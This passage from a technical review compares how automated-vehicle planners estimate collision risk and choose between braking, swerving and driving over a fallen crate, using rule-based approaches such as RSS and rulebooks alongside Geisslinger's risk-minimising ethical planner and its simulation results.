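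*AETHER* (2026) shows how much a simulated estimate of harm depends on how the other traffic behaves. When other vehicles in a simulator replay recorded movements, they cannot react to the automated vehicle and often run into the back of it. When the traffic could react, collisions that were not the automated vehicle's fault fell by an average of 0.28 per run across four planners. In the replayed traffic, the automated vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² shortly before only 6 per cent of these collisions, so sudden braking was rarely the cause. Replayed traffic would therefore give far too high an estimate of the 0.20 for the following car. Besides being able to react, the simulated drivers need realistic reaction times for an emergency stop.

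Predicted risks can be too high or too low. *CoSel* (2026) compares predicted and observed collisions for a planner in simulated towns. With data from the car and from roadside sensors, the planner overestimated the risk. The observed collision frequency was 0.24 when the predicted risk was 0.35, and 0.57 when it was 0.75. But when the planner had only the car's own sensors, 7.1 per cent of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit something. Such an error would matter in the crate case, where the swerve is attractive because its predicted risk is so low. If the true probability of hitting the motorcyclist were 7.1 per cent, the swerve's total would be about 0.044, more than four times that of driving over the crate.

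*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions a predictor that gives a score of zero whenever no predicted path overlaps the planned one. A clear lane can therefore get the same score as one in which a rider might be half a metre outside the predicted path.

The most thorough test of calibration used a small simulated robot rather than a car. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) sent the robot down a corridor full of pedestrians and varied the uncertainty its software assumed. In the most crowded setting, when the forecasts were overconfident, the average predicted risk was below 0.1 per cent, but the robot was within collision distance of someone about 5 per cent of the time. When the forecasts were deliberately cautious, the predicted risk was 1.6 per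 cent and the observed figure was 4.1 per cent, so the software still underestimated the risk.

Assuming more uncertainty can make a vehicle less safe, because the software may calculate a lower risk from worse information. When the researchers also added uncertainty about the robot's own position, the share of successful runs fell from 95 to 67 per cent, and the robot drove faster. They call this effect probability dilution. Suppose that a rider is most likely to be directly in the car's path, and that a collision happens if the rider is within 1 m of the path's centre line. If the standard deviation of the rider's estimated position is 0.5 m, the collision probability is 95 per cent. If it is 5 m, the collision probability falls to 16 per cent, because the same total probability is spread over a much wider area.

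The choice of scoring method also affects whether researchers notice overconfidence. The Brier score, which averages the squared error, was 0.047 for an overconfident version and 0.035 for a cautious one. The log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 1.04 for the overconfident version and 0.13 for the cautious one. When collisions are rare, a model that always predicts "no risk" gets a good Brier score.

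*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) reports that the usual way of training bell-curve forecasts tends to make them overconfident or underconfident. A different training objective made the forecasts more reliable and improved the planner that used them. In an example from *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a planner with a poorly calibrated predictor did not account for a car that might turn right, while the same planner with a better calibrated predictor kept clear of it. *MotoSafety* (2026) reports a close match between predicted and observed collisions for motorcyclists in a riding simulator. This is encouraging, but a model can lose its calibration when the riders or roads differ from those in its training data.

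### Errors that move together

When several collisions are possible, Geisslinger and colleagues combine the risks as if they were independent, by multiplying the chances of escaping each one:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) …

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same approach for injuries in two colliding vehicles. For risks as small as those in the crate case, the result is nearly the same as adding the risks. Braking comes to 0.00798 instead of 0.008.

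Errors are more serious when they are in inputs that several estimates share. The emergency steering system in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) treats the friction coefficient as known when it calculates the sharpest curve the car can take. If the road is more slippery than assumed, the risk estimates for braking and swerving are both too low, while the estimate for driving over hardly changes. If the sensors miss the motorcyclist, the estimates for swerving and driving over are too low, while the estimate for braking is unaffected. Repeating the calculation with the same inputs won't reveal either error.

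### Second impacts

The delta-v formula describes a single collision, but a crash may involve several. If the first impact has probability p₁ and harm H₁, and is followed with probability p₂ by a second with harm H₂, the risk is roughly

R = p₁ · (H₁ + p₂ · H₂)

Hitting a 20 kg crate barely slows the car, so the second impact may account for nearly all the harm. If one in five damaged cars then lost control and struck a barrier with a delta-v of 60 km/h, the harm would be 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.06, which is the table's figure for driving over. A planner that counted only the first impact would estimate the harm as close to zero and choose to drive over crates far too often.

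Braking first usually makes a second impact milder, since a car that slows from 90 to 29 km/h loses 90 per cent of its kinetic energy. But a car stopped on a motorway is itself an obstacle. If a car of equal mass hits it from behind at 90 km/h, the stopped car's delta-v is 45 km/h, and Wang's rear-end curve gives a risk of serious injury of about 5 per cent at that delta-v.

Monfort and Mueller point out that vehicles with high fronts tend to throw pedestrians forward, where the vehicle may run them over. Their curve includes such injuries to the extent they occurred in the sample. An automated vehicle could cause less harm than the curve predicts if it keeps braking after the first impact, and much more if it drives on.

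Swerving can make a vehicle roll over, and there is little recent evidence on this risk. *Cervical vertebral and spinal cord injuries in rollover occupants* uses data from US crashes between 2017 and 2022 involving newer cars, but one category of neck injury contained only five cases.

### Who is in the injury data, and who is in the car?

Nearly all the injury curves come from crashes between human-driven vehicles. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) fits a severity model to crashes of automated vehicles instead, but serious injuries are so rare in these crashes that the model's highest class is "Moderate-plus injury". Engineers therefore still depend on older data from human-driven vehicles to estimate the risk of serious injury.

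Wang's sample includes only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, so the frontal curve gives an 18 per cent chance of at least a minor injury even at a delta-v of zero. Wang also warns that delta-v estimates are less reliable for sideswipes, rollovers and impacts with narrow objects. A failed swerve is likely to end in one of these, so the data are weakest for swerving, the response that depends on them most.

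A scale that counts only serious injuries also leaves out much of the harm from braking. At a delta-v of 18 km/h in a rear-end crash, Wang's curves give a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious injury and a 26 per cent chance of some injury. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) reports that 21.3 per cent of drivers struck from behind were injured, compared with 12.8 per cent of the drivers who hit them. If serious injuries followed the same ratio, the occupants' harm from braking for the crate would be 0.033 instead of 0.02, and the total for braking would be about 0.011, the highest of the three responses.

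Robotaxi passengers often sit in the back, where their risk of injury may differ from that in the front. *Injury severity data for front and second row passengers in frontal crashes* reports serious injuries to 0.9 per cent of belted passengers in the second row and 1.6 per cent of those in the front, but the margins of error overlap. The seat matters more in side impacts. *Reconstructing Real-World Vehicle Side-Impact Accidents to Computationally Investigate Far-Side Occupant Injury Risk* cites a study of 380 crashes in which 72 per cent of the deaths and serious injuries were among occupants on the side of the impact. A robotaxi can detect which seats its passengers are using and could include that in its estimate of harm.

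An automated vehicle can seldom tell how many people are in another vehicle. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving each road user a single harm value, regardless of how many people a vehicle carries. A full minibus then counts the same as a car with only a driver. If there were four people in the car behind, each facing the same risk, the total estimated harm of braking in the crate case would rise from 0.008 to 0.020.

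## What do rule-based methods tell the vehicle to do?

In the crate case, swerving had the lowest total risk by only 0.001, and a slightly worse forecast made it the most dangerous choice. Rule-based methods rank the things a vehicle must avoid, or prescribe a response, instead of adding up the risks. The choice then depends on which rules the designers wrote and how they ordered them.

### Priority lists

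The simplest rule is a list of what to avoid hitting, with the most important first. In December 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, gave the best-documented list from a developer. The Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'* reports that the system works hardest to avoid vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. Urmson kept to broad types because the cars could not tell one kind of person from another ("convict versus nun").

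Daimler denied making even general comparisons. The blog Ethics Alarms (2017) quotes the company as saying that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. The blog calls this nonsense because a self-driving car must weigh them. Urmson's list at least lets a car treat a pedestrian differently from a wall without comparing one pedestrian with another.

Taken literally, though, the list does not account for how hard the car would hit each thing. Suppose a car must hit either a bridge pier at 60 km/h or the back of a similar car that is travelling 20 km/h slower. If it followed the list, it would hit the pier. The occupants' risk of serious injury, based on the frontal injury curve in the previous section, would be about 28 per cent if they hit the pier and 0.3 per cent if they hit the other car. Urmson was describing where the system puts most effort, so Google's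 software may never have followed the list this literally.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) ranks death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage, and it gives priority to vulnerable road users. If two options would cause similar injuries, the vehicle uses a separate safety metric to choose between them. The rules should be public, partly to discourage carmakers from protecting their own customers too much.

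*Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of Sheffield, simulated an agent with a longer list of concerns. The eight concerns include harming as few people as possible, sparing the passengers and sparing people outside the vehicle. The user sets their order by picking one of five ethical theories. The utilitarian setting puts the number of people harmed first, the Kantian and altruist settings put people outside first, and the egoist setting puts passengers first. Animals and objects always come last.

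The agent brakes if there is time, and otherwise steers left, steers right or carries straight on. In one scenario, the car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when someone steps out, with an oncoming lorry to the left and a parked car to the right. With one passenger and two pedestrians, all five settings steered into the parked car. With two passengers and one pedestrian, the utilitarian and egoist settings drove straight on and hit the pedestrian.

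This result is strange for a utilitarian, because the agent weighed two people in the car against one outside without considering how badly each would be hurt. According to the earlier curves, hitting a parked car of equal mass at 50 km/h gives each passenger a risk of serious injury of about 1 per cent, while the pedestrian's risk of serious or fatal injury at that speed is 55 per cent. Millan Blanquel acknowledges that the agent also does not account for uncertainty.

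The agent prints its reasoning, which makes its mistakes much easier to spot than similar ones in a neural network. The thesis scores types of crash using US fatality statistics, with 0.072 for a rear-end crash and 0.010 for a head-on one. But in the case with two pedestrians, the log for the setting based on John Rawls's theory of justice lists a rear-end crash on the right with a score of 0.027 and a head-on crash on the left with a score of 0.072. With the scores in the thesis's table, the agent would have steered left into the lorry.

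### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from who would be responsible for a crash. Their model, developed at Mobileye and known as RSS, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. Under its five rules, a car must not run into someone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

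The rule about hitting someone from behind requires a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

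For two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 39.1, or about 30 m. Lowering b_min to 4 m/s² increases the gap to 58 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because they determine how safe the car is and how much it obstructs traffic.

A car that keeps the gap required by the formula can still encounter the crate 35 m ahead. The formula assumes that the object in front slows no faster than a braking vehicle, but a crate can stop almost where it lands. For a stationary obstacle, the last term disappears and the required gap is 69 m. The paper accepts this kind of risk because treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow.

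When the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. RSS similarly sets a minimum sideways distance. Two vehicles are in danger only when both distances are too short, and the response depends on which became too short last. A car that drifts towards a motorcyclist alongside therefore has to stop drifting, while a car that closes in from behind has to brake.

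Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every car on a multi-lane road responds this way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover (a program that checks each step of a proof) to confirm the result for cars following one another. The paper also produced code that monitors whether a simulated car follows the model.

The duty to avoid an accident matters most for the crate. Formally, it applies when another road user has failed to respond properly. If an evasive manoeuvre would avoid the collision without breaching the car's basic duties to everyone else, the car must take it. Otherwise, its basic duty applies, which means braking for something ahead.

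Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not rank responses when all of them end in a collision. It has no rule for choosing between hitting a crate and hitting a person, or between a gentle impact and a violent one. It does not include driving over an obstacle as an option, because it counts contact with even a cardboard box as a collision. A crate also has no duties under RSS, so designers would have to treat it as a badly behaved vehicle for the formal rule to apply at all.

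RSS has influenced engineering standards, but they don't require it. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but doesn't specify the values to assume.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that can rank collisions, from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might measure how long the car was above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid someone still slows as much as possible.

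No outcome counts as impossible, so unlike a hard constraint, a rulebook still gives an answer when every path touches something.

The rulebook then orders the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less. When the rules form a single ranking, this gives a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule matters only between outcomes that tie on every higher one.

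The ranking can also be incomplete. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can pass a stationary obstacle either by staying in its lane with little clearance or by crossing the line with more. A regulator could require the car to get past without specifying which option is better, and leave that choice to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, or a new rule below all the others, never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook.

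In a planning experiment, a car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by impact speed, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

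The benefit of that swerve was probably small. A car that brakes straight hits at about 15 km/h, and an extra metre of braking would reduce this to about 12 km/h. But the fault rule would give the same answer even if the difference were large. If fault strictly comes first, the car would choose a fatal crash that someone else caused over a light scrape that is its own fault.

### Solving for one rule at a time

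A vehicle can apply a lexicographic order through model predictive control, a method in which the controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier controller that ranks road users and reduces collision risk in that order. In general, such a controller solves a series of problems:

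1. Find the lowest possible risk J₁* to the highest-ranked group.
2. Among trajectories with J₁ ≤ J₁*, find the lowest risk J₂* to the next group.
3. Continue down the list, keeping every earlier limit.

Solving several problems takes longer than solving one, which matters when the vehicle has 1.4 seconds left. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) combines the ordered rules into a single function with an adjustable parameter, so a standard search method can handle them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) writes the rules in a formal language that can express timing and distance, such as staying at least a metre from a cyclist for the next three seconds.

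### What the rules choose for the crate

The table applies different rules to the invented risks from the previous section. The numbers are in the order brake, swerve, drive over.

| Rule | Basis for the choice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, then come to a stop | Only braking aims to do both | Brake |
| Vulnerable road users first | 0, 0.006, 0.001 | Brake |
| All people outside the vehicle first | 0.004, 0.006, 0.001 | Drive over |
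| Occupants first | 0.004, 0.001, 0.009 | Swerve |
| RSS, if the software assumes a motorcyclist is there | Swerving would endanger the rider | Brake |
| RSS, if the software assumes the lane is empty | Swerving avoids the accident | Swerve |

Davnall's rule of always braking agrees with the first row. Although the next two rules sound almost the same, they lead to different responses because the people in the following car are outside the vehicle but are not vulnerable road users. If the vehicle must put only motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians first, it brakes, because braking poses no risk to the rider. If it must put everyone outside first, it cannot brake, because braking would endanger the people behind.

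The choice under the narrower rule depends on the 0.001 risk that debris will hit the motorcyclist, which most engineers would struggle to estimate. If the designers leave debris out, braking and driving over tie at zero. The next item on Urmson's list, other vehicles, then breaks the tie in favor of driving over, because it avoids the rear-end collision.

What RSS tells the vehicle to do can depend on how probable an object must be before the perception software reports it. The basic RSS formulas do not accept probabilities, so if there is a 30 per cent chance that the object in the next lane is a motorcyclist, the software has to report either a rider or no rider. RSS requires the swerve if the software reports riders only above 50 per cent, but forbids it if the threshold is 20 per cent. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites extensions for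 uncertain perception and for swerving.

### When a tiny gain outweighs a large loss

The rule that puts people outside first selects driving over because it lowers their risk from 0.004 to 0.001. Driving over also raises the occupants' risk from 0.004 to 0.009. The rule would select the same option if the occupants' risk rose to 0.5, because in a strict order their risk counts only when options tie on the risk to people outside.

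The usual remedy is a tolerance. The controller treats options as tied if they come within a margin ε of the best:

J₁ ≤ J₁* + ε

With no tolerance, the car drives over the crate. With ε = 0.003, braking counts as tied with driving over, and the car brakes because that is safer for its occupants. With ε = 0.005, swerving also counts as tied, and the car swerves. The tolerance is therefore as hard to choose as a weight in a cost function, and it matters just as much.

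A tolerance can also make the choice between two responses depend on a third. If ε is still 0.003 but the planner runs out of time before evaluating driving over, braking has the lowest risk to people outside the car, at 0.004. The limit therefore rises to 0.007, and swerving qualifies. The car swerves, although it would have braked if driving over had been evaluated. Sorting risks into fixed bands prevents this, but two almost equal risks can then fall into different bands.

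Censi and colleagues also allow the remedy of placing two rules at the same level and merging them into a weighted sum. This makes sense when both rules protect people. A strict order is easier to defend between safety and comfort, because few passengers would want a smoother ride if it put a cyclist in real danger. Even then, designers need a cut-off for negligible risk, or the car would make the ride as uncomfortable as necessary to remove the last trace of danger.

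### Gaps, conflicts and the case for written rules

Urmson gave the standard objection to fixed rules a few months before he described his list. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), he said that engineers could not program a response to every possible situation, and that Google relied on machine learning to handle unexpected ones. This is compatible with his priority list, which ranks what matters without prescribing a manoeuvre for each scene.

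Rulebooks reduce the gaps in the same way, by scoring outcomes, but someone still has to think of the relevant outcomes. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be settled, and wanted public debate and regulation to decide the other important priorities.

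More rules create more conflicts. RSS is designed to avoid them on roads with shared lanes, because a car can work out its duty to each vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. Where routes cross or merge, its duties to two vehicles can conflict, so RSS adds rules about which route has priority. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the original RSS rules are written as equations of motion, which makes their logical consequences hard to derive. The paper translates RSS into a logic of obligation and permission so that engineers can look for those consequences before a car encounters them.

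Written rules also partly address a problem with road testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A safety proof avoids the need for those miles, but it holds only if its assumptions do. The proof for following traffic doesn't cover a motorcyclist the vehicle fails to detect or a crate that stops instantly, so engineers still have to test perception and check how often real traffic breaks the assumptions.

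Predictability is a stronger advantage. Anyone who reads the fault-ranked rulebook can work out that the car will stay in its lane in the two-vehicle experiment, and can object before the car is on the road. With a weighted sum, the car's choice may change when an engineer adjusts a comfort setting. But a rule's result is only as predictable as its inputs, as the two RSS rows in the table show.

### Putting rules around a learned model

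Engineers can combine written rules with a learned driving model. The definition of RSS doesn't depend on how the planner works, so a separate program can check the distances in any trajectory a neural network proposes. The introduction to RSS cites the simplex architecture, an older design for this purpose in which a complex controller drives while conditions are safe and a simpler, verified one takes over when they are not. For RSS, the simpler controller would carry out the required response.

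Like the checks at Waymo and Zoox, this check can't rank paths that all end in contact. A rulebook could rank them, because it also scores unacceptable outcomes.

Some recent work builds ethical priorities into training instead of writing them as rules. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* argues that reacting ethically to rare emergencies is not enough. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. A model trained this way can respond to scenes that no rule covers, but engineers can't read its priorities from a list.

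A combined system could use the learned model to generate trajectories and a rulebook to select among them. The designers would then have to make sure the trajectories are varied enough. A network trained mostly on ordinary driving might generate ten versions of braking and two of changing lane, and if none lines the car up to straddle the crate, the rulebook cannot select that response.

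## What do methods that minimise risk do differently?

A method that minimises risk adds up the danger a trajectory poses to each person and picks the trajectory with the smallest sum. Nobody has to decide in advance whether a motorcyclist ranks above a car. A tiny gain for one person also can't outweigh a large loss for another, as it can under a strict order of rules. In the simplest form, the vehicle picks the trajectory u with the lowest value of

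R_total(u) = p₁(u)·H₁(u) + p₂(u)·H₂(u) + …

Each person at risk adds one term, their collision probability times their harm. In the crate case, a vehicle that follows this rule swerves.

The transport researcher Noah Goodall argued for this approach in 2016, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the article for the point that the same calculation covers ordinary driving as well as dilemmas. For example, a car between a lorry and a cyclist shifts risk from one side to the other whenever it moves sideways in its lane, even when there is no emergency.

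The sum does not reflect who bears the risk. Suppose one option gives one person a 50 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, scored as 1, and puts a second person at no risk, for a total of 0.5. The other option gives each person a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6, for a total of 0.6. The simple method picks the first option, although many people would prefer to spread the risk. Geisslinger uses this example to argue for adding further terms.

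### How the Munich planner narrows the choice

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 builds its candidate trajectories by combining different sideways movements with different speeds. Once it has estimated their risks, it sorts them into four levels, listed here from best to worst:

1. valid
2. above the maximum acceptable risk
3. in collision with something on the planned path
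4. physically impossible

The planner keeps only the trajectories on the best level that isn't empty. It therefore always has something to carry out, even when every path touches an obstacle. Among the trajectories that remain, it picks the one with the lowest cost. If they are valid, the cost is

J_total(u) = J_risk(u) + J_comfort(u) + J_mobility(u)

On any lower level, only J_risk counts, not the jerk of an emergency stop or the distance from the lane centre. The car therefore can't drive into a crate merely because that gives the smoothest ride.

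The sorting can decide the crate case before the planner calculates any cost. Even full braking ends in contact with the crate, so if the collision check includes the crate, braking and driving over it both fall to the third level. The swerve exceeds the acceptable risk, but it probably misses the rider, so it stays on the second level. The planner would then have to swerve whatever the weights were, even if the chance of hitting the rider were 20 per cent instead of 1. Although the planner is designed to balance risks, it strictly ranks a likely miss above any certain contact, including contact with an empty crate.

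### The four risk terms

When several trajectories share the best level, the risk cost decides between them:

J_risk = w_B·(J_B − J_R) + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M

Each w is a weight. J_B is the average risk to the n road users in the scene:

J_B(u) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. Dividing by n doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest total, so on its own the term leads to the same choice as the simple sum.

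J_E measures inequality as the average difference in risk between two road users:

J_E(u) = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

On its own, this term can lead to absurd choices. If two people are both certain to suffer the greatest possible harm, their risks are equal, so the term is zero. The planner would choose that outcome over giving only one of them a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1.

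J_M is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely:

J_M(u) = (max Hᵢ(u))^γ, with γ ≥ 1

The idea comes from John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. Harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, so the exponent γ shrinks this term to a size comparable with the others. Used alone, the term would make a car accept a guaranteed harm of 0.5 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.6.

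J_R reduces the weight given to people who helped to create the danger:

J_R(u) = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1

A road user gets a higher r for breaking a traffic rule, or for being the rear driver in a possible rear-end collision. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r because their vehicles create more danger on the road than bicycles do. One purpose of r is to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated vehicles just because they know the vehicles will stop.

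One preprint of the article has J_B where J_R should be in the cost formula. That must be a misprint, because J_B would cancel itself out and the cost would leave out total risk. The text describes J_R, and the July 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues has J_R in the formula.

Even with J_R in place, the formula has a flaw, because J_B is an average while J_R is a sum. Suppose one of three road users has an r of 0.5. Raising that person's risk by 0.003 adds 0.001 to J_B but subtracts 0.0015 through J_R, so the planner would favour endangering them. In his dissertation, Geisslinger divides J_R by the number of road users. With that correction, a responsible person's risk counts for less but never counts in a manoeuvre's favour.

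### What each objective picks for the crate

The table applies these terms to the invented risks, assuming all three responses are on the same validity level. The occupants, the following car and the possible motorcyclist count as three road users.

| Objective | Brake | Swerve | Drive over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.010 | Swerve |
| Most equal risks (J_E) | 0.0027 | 0.0040 | 0.0060 | Brake |
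| Least worst-case harm | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Brake |
| Least total risk, with the follower's risk halved | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | Brake |

Braking is much better on worst-case harm, because the worst it can cause is a mild rear-end collision. That comparison leaves out the 1 per cent probability that made the swerve attractive.

Taking responsibility into account can change the choice of manoeuvre. If the driver behind is following too closely, an r of just over 0.25 is enough to switch it from swerving to braking. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values of r to future research, so for now an engineer would have to choose one.

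The equality result depends on whom the software counts. Braking puts two groups at a risk of 0.004 and leaves the rider at zero. Suppose the software also counts five cars in other lanes that none of the responses endangers. Most pairs then include someone at zero risk, and braking puts two groups at higher risk than these cars, while swerving puts mainly one. The equality term falls to 0.00171 for braking and 0.00168 for swerving, so the car swerves, even though nobody's risk has changed. A planner that counts every vehicle within 100 m could therefore choose differently from one that counts only those nearby.

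When the terms are combined, the exponent γ matters as much as the weights. Geisslinger used a survey to derive weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst-case harm. With these weights and no responsibility term, the car brakes when γ = 10, because braking scores 0.0017, compared with 0.0025 for driving over and 0.0038 for swerving. When γ = 20, the worst-case term almost disappears, because 0.6 to the power of 20 is about 0.00004, and swerving has the lowest score by a very small margin.

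An exponent of 20 is plausible. In Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk to the automated vehicle was about 0.00003, and reducing a harm of 0.6 to that level takes an exponent of about 20. But the risks in an emergency are over a hundred times greater, so if engineers tune the exponent to ordinary driving, the term that protects the worst-off may have almost no influence when a crash is likely.

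### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made urban, rural and motorway scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term.

In the published test, the researchers weighted the principles equally as an example, without claiming that those weights were right. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put the vehicle itself at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and put pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the vehicle at clearly lower risk. The planners differed less in the accidents that occurred in the simulation, which the researchers attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

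The dissertation repeats the test with the survey weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table below gives the total harm across all simulated collisions. Each harm value is the probability of a serious injury, so a total of 15 corresponds to about 15 serious injuries. The column for other people outside is the difference between two of Geisslinger's figures.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other people outside | Total |
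|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical mixture | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-case harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Taking risk into account at all made the largest difference. Even the selfish planner cut total harm by 46 per cent compared with the standard one, and most of that benefit went to people outside the vehicle. Crashes tend to hurt both sides, so a planner that avoids them to protect its own occupants also protects others.

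Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only another 2 per cent, but it changed who was hurt. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 56 per cent. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated vehicle, whose harm rose by 0.51. But harm to everyone else outside the automated vehicle, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07, about twice as much.

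The mixture barely differs from the planner that minimises total risk alone. It reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 units but increased harm to everyone combined by 0.31. With so few accidents, either difference could be due to chance. These results therefore provide only weak support for the extra terms, although the terms might matter more in scenes where one person would bear most of the danger.

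The planner that considered only worst-case harm was meant to protect the worst-off, but it caused more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner, and nearly as much harm overall as the planner that ignored risk. It avoids severe but improbable crashes even when that makes milder ones much more likely. The equality planner protected vulnerable road users best, but it caused 36 per cent more total harm than the planner that minimised total risk.

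Several features of the simulation limit how well these numbers apply to real roads. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react, so a car behind may drive into an automated vehicle that slows down. For the same reason, Geisslinger and colleagues could not test the responsibility term. Many of the hand-made scenes are also deliberately difficult. The winning planners in a 2023 competition on such scenarios solved between 36 and 50 per cent of them. The software considers uncertainty about where others will go, but not about what the sensors have detected, so it does not account for a 30 per cent chance that an object is a motorcyclist.

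Computing time is also a practical problem. The group's open code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, takes about 48 hours to run all the scenarios in ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Geisslinger estimates that a full run involves planning about a million trajectories, or about 1.7 seconds of computing for each, which is longer than the 1.4 seconds the car takes to reach the crate. Some of that time is spent simulating and recording the scene, and production code would be much faster than research code in Python. When TUM (2023) announced the planner, it had run only in simulation, and the university intended to try it on a research vehicle.

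### How much risk is acceptable?

The maximum acceptable risk, R_max, affects driving mainly before an emergency begins. Write U for all the trajectories the planner has generated. If some of them satisfy

R(u) ≤ R_max

the planner must choose among those. If none do, it chooses from the whole of U by risk alone.

Geisslinger demonstrates this with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving slowly eventually exceeds the penalty for the risk. With R_max set to one in ten million, it stays behind, without needing any rule about overtaking or safe distances. But when the planner looked only one second ahead instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

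Geisslinger also added the limit to the ethical planner in the 2,000 scenarios. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm by 21 per cent, from 15.21 to 12.00. This reduction was ten times as large as the one from switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one. A stricter limit of one in a million raised the harm again, to 12.73. He suspects that the fixed traffic caused this increase, because driving slowly or stopping is dangerous when nobody behind will brake.

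The limit can't help once the crate has landed, because every response puts somebody at a risk of at least 4 in 1,000 and the loosest limit tested was 1 in 1,000. A few seconds earlier, it could help by making the car keep a longer gap behind a truck with a badly secured load, if the software can recognise such a load as a risk.

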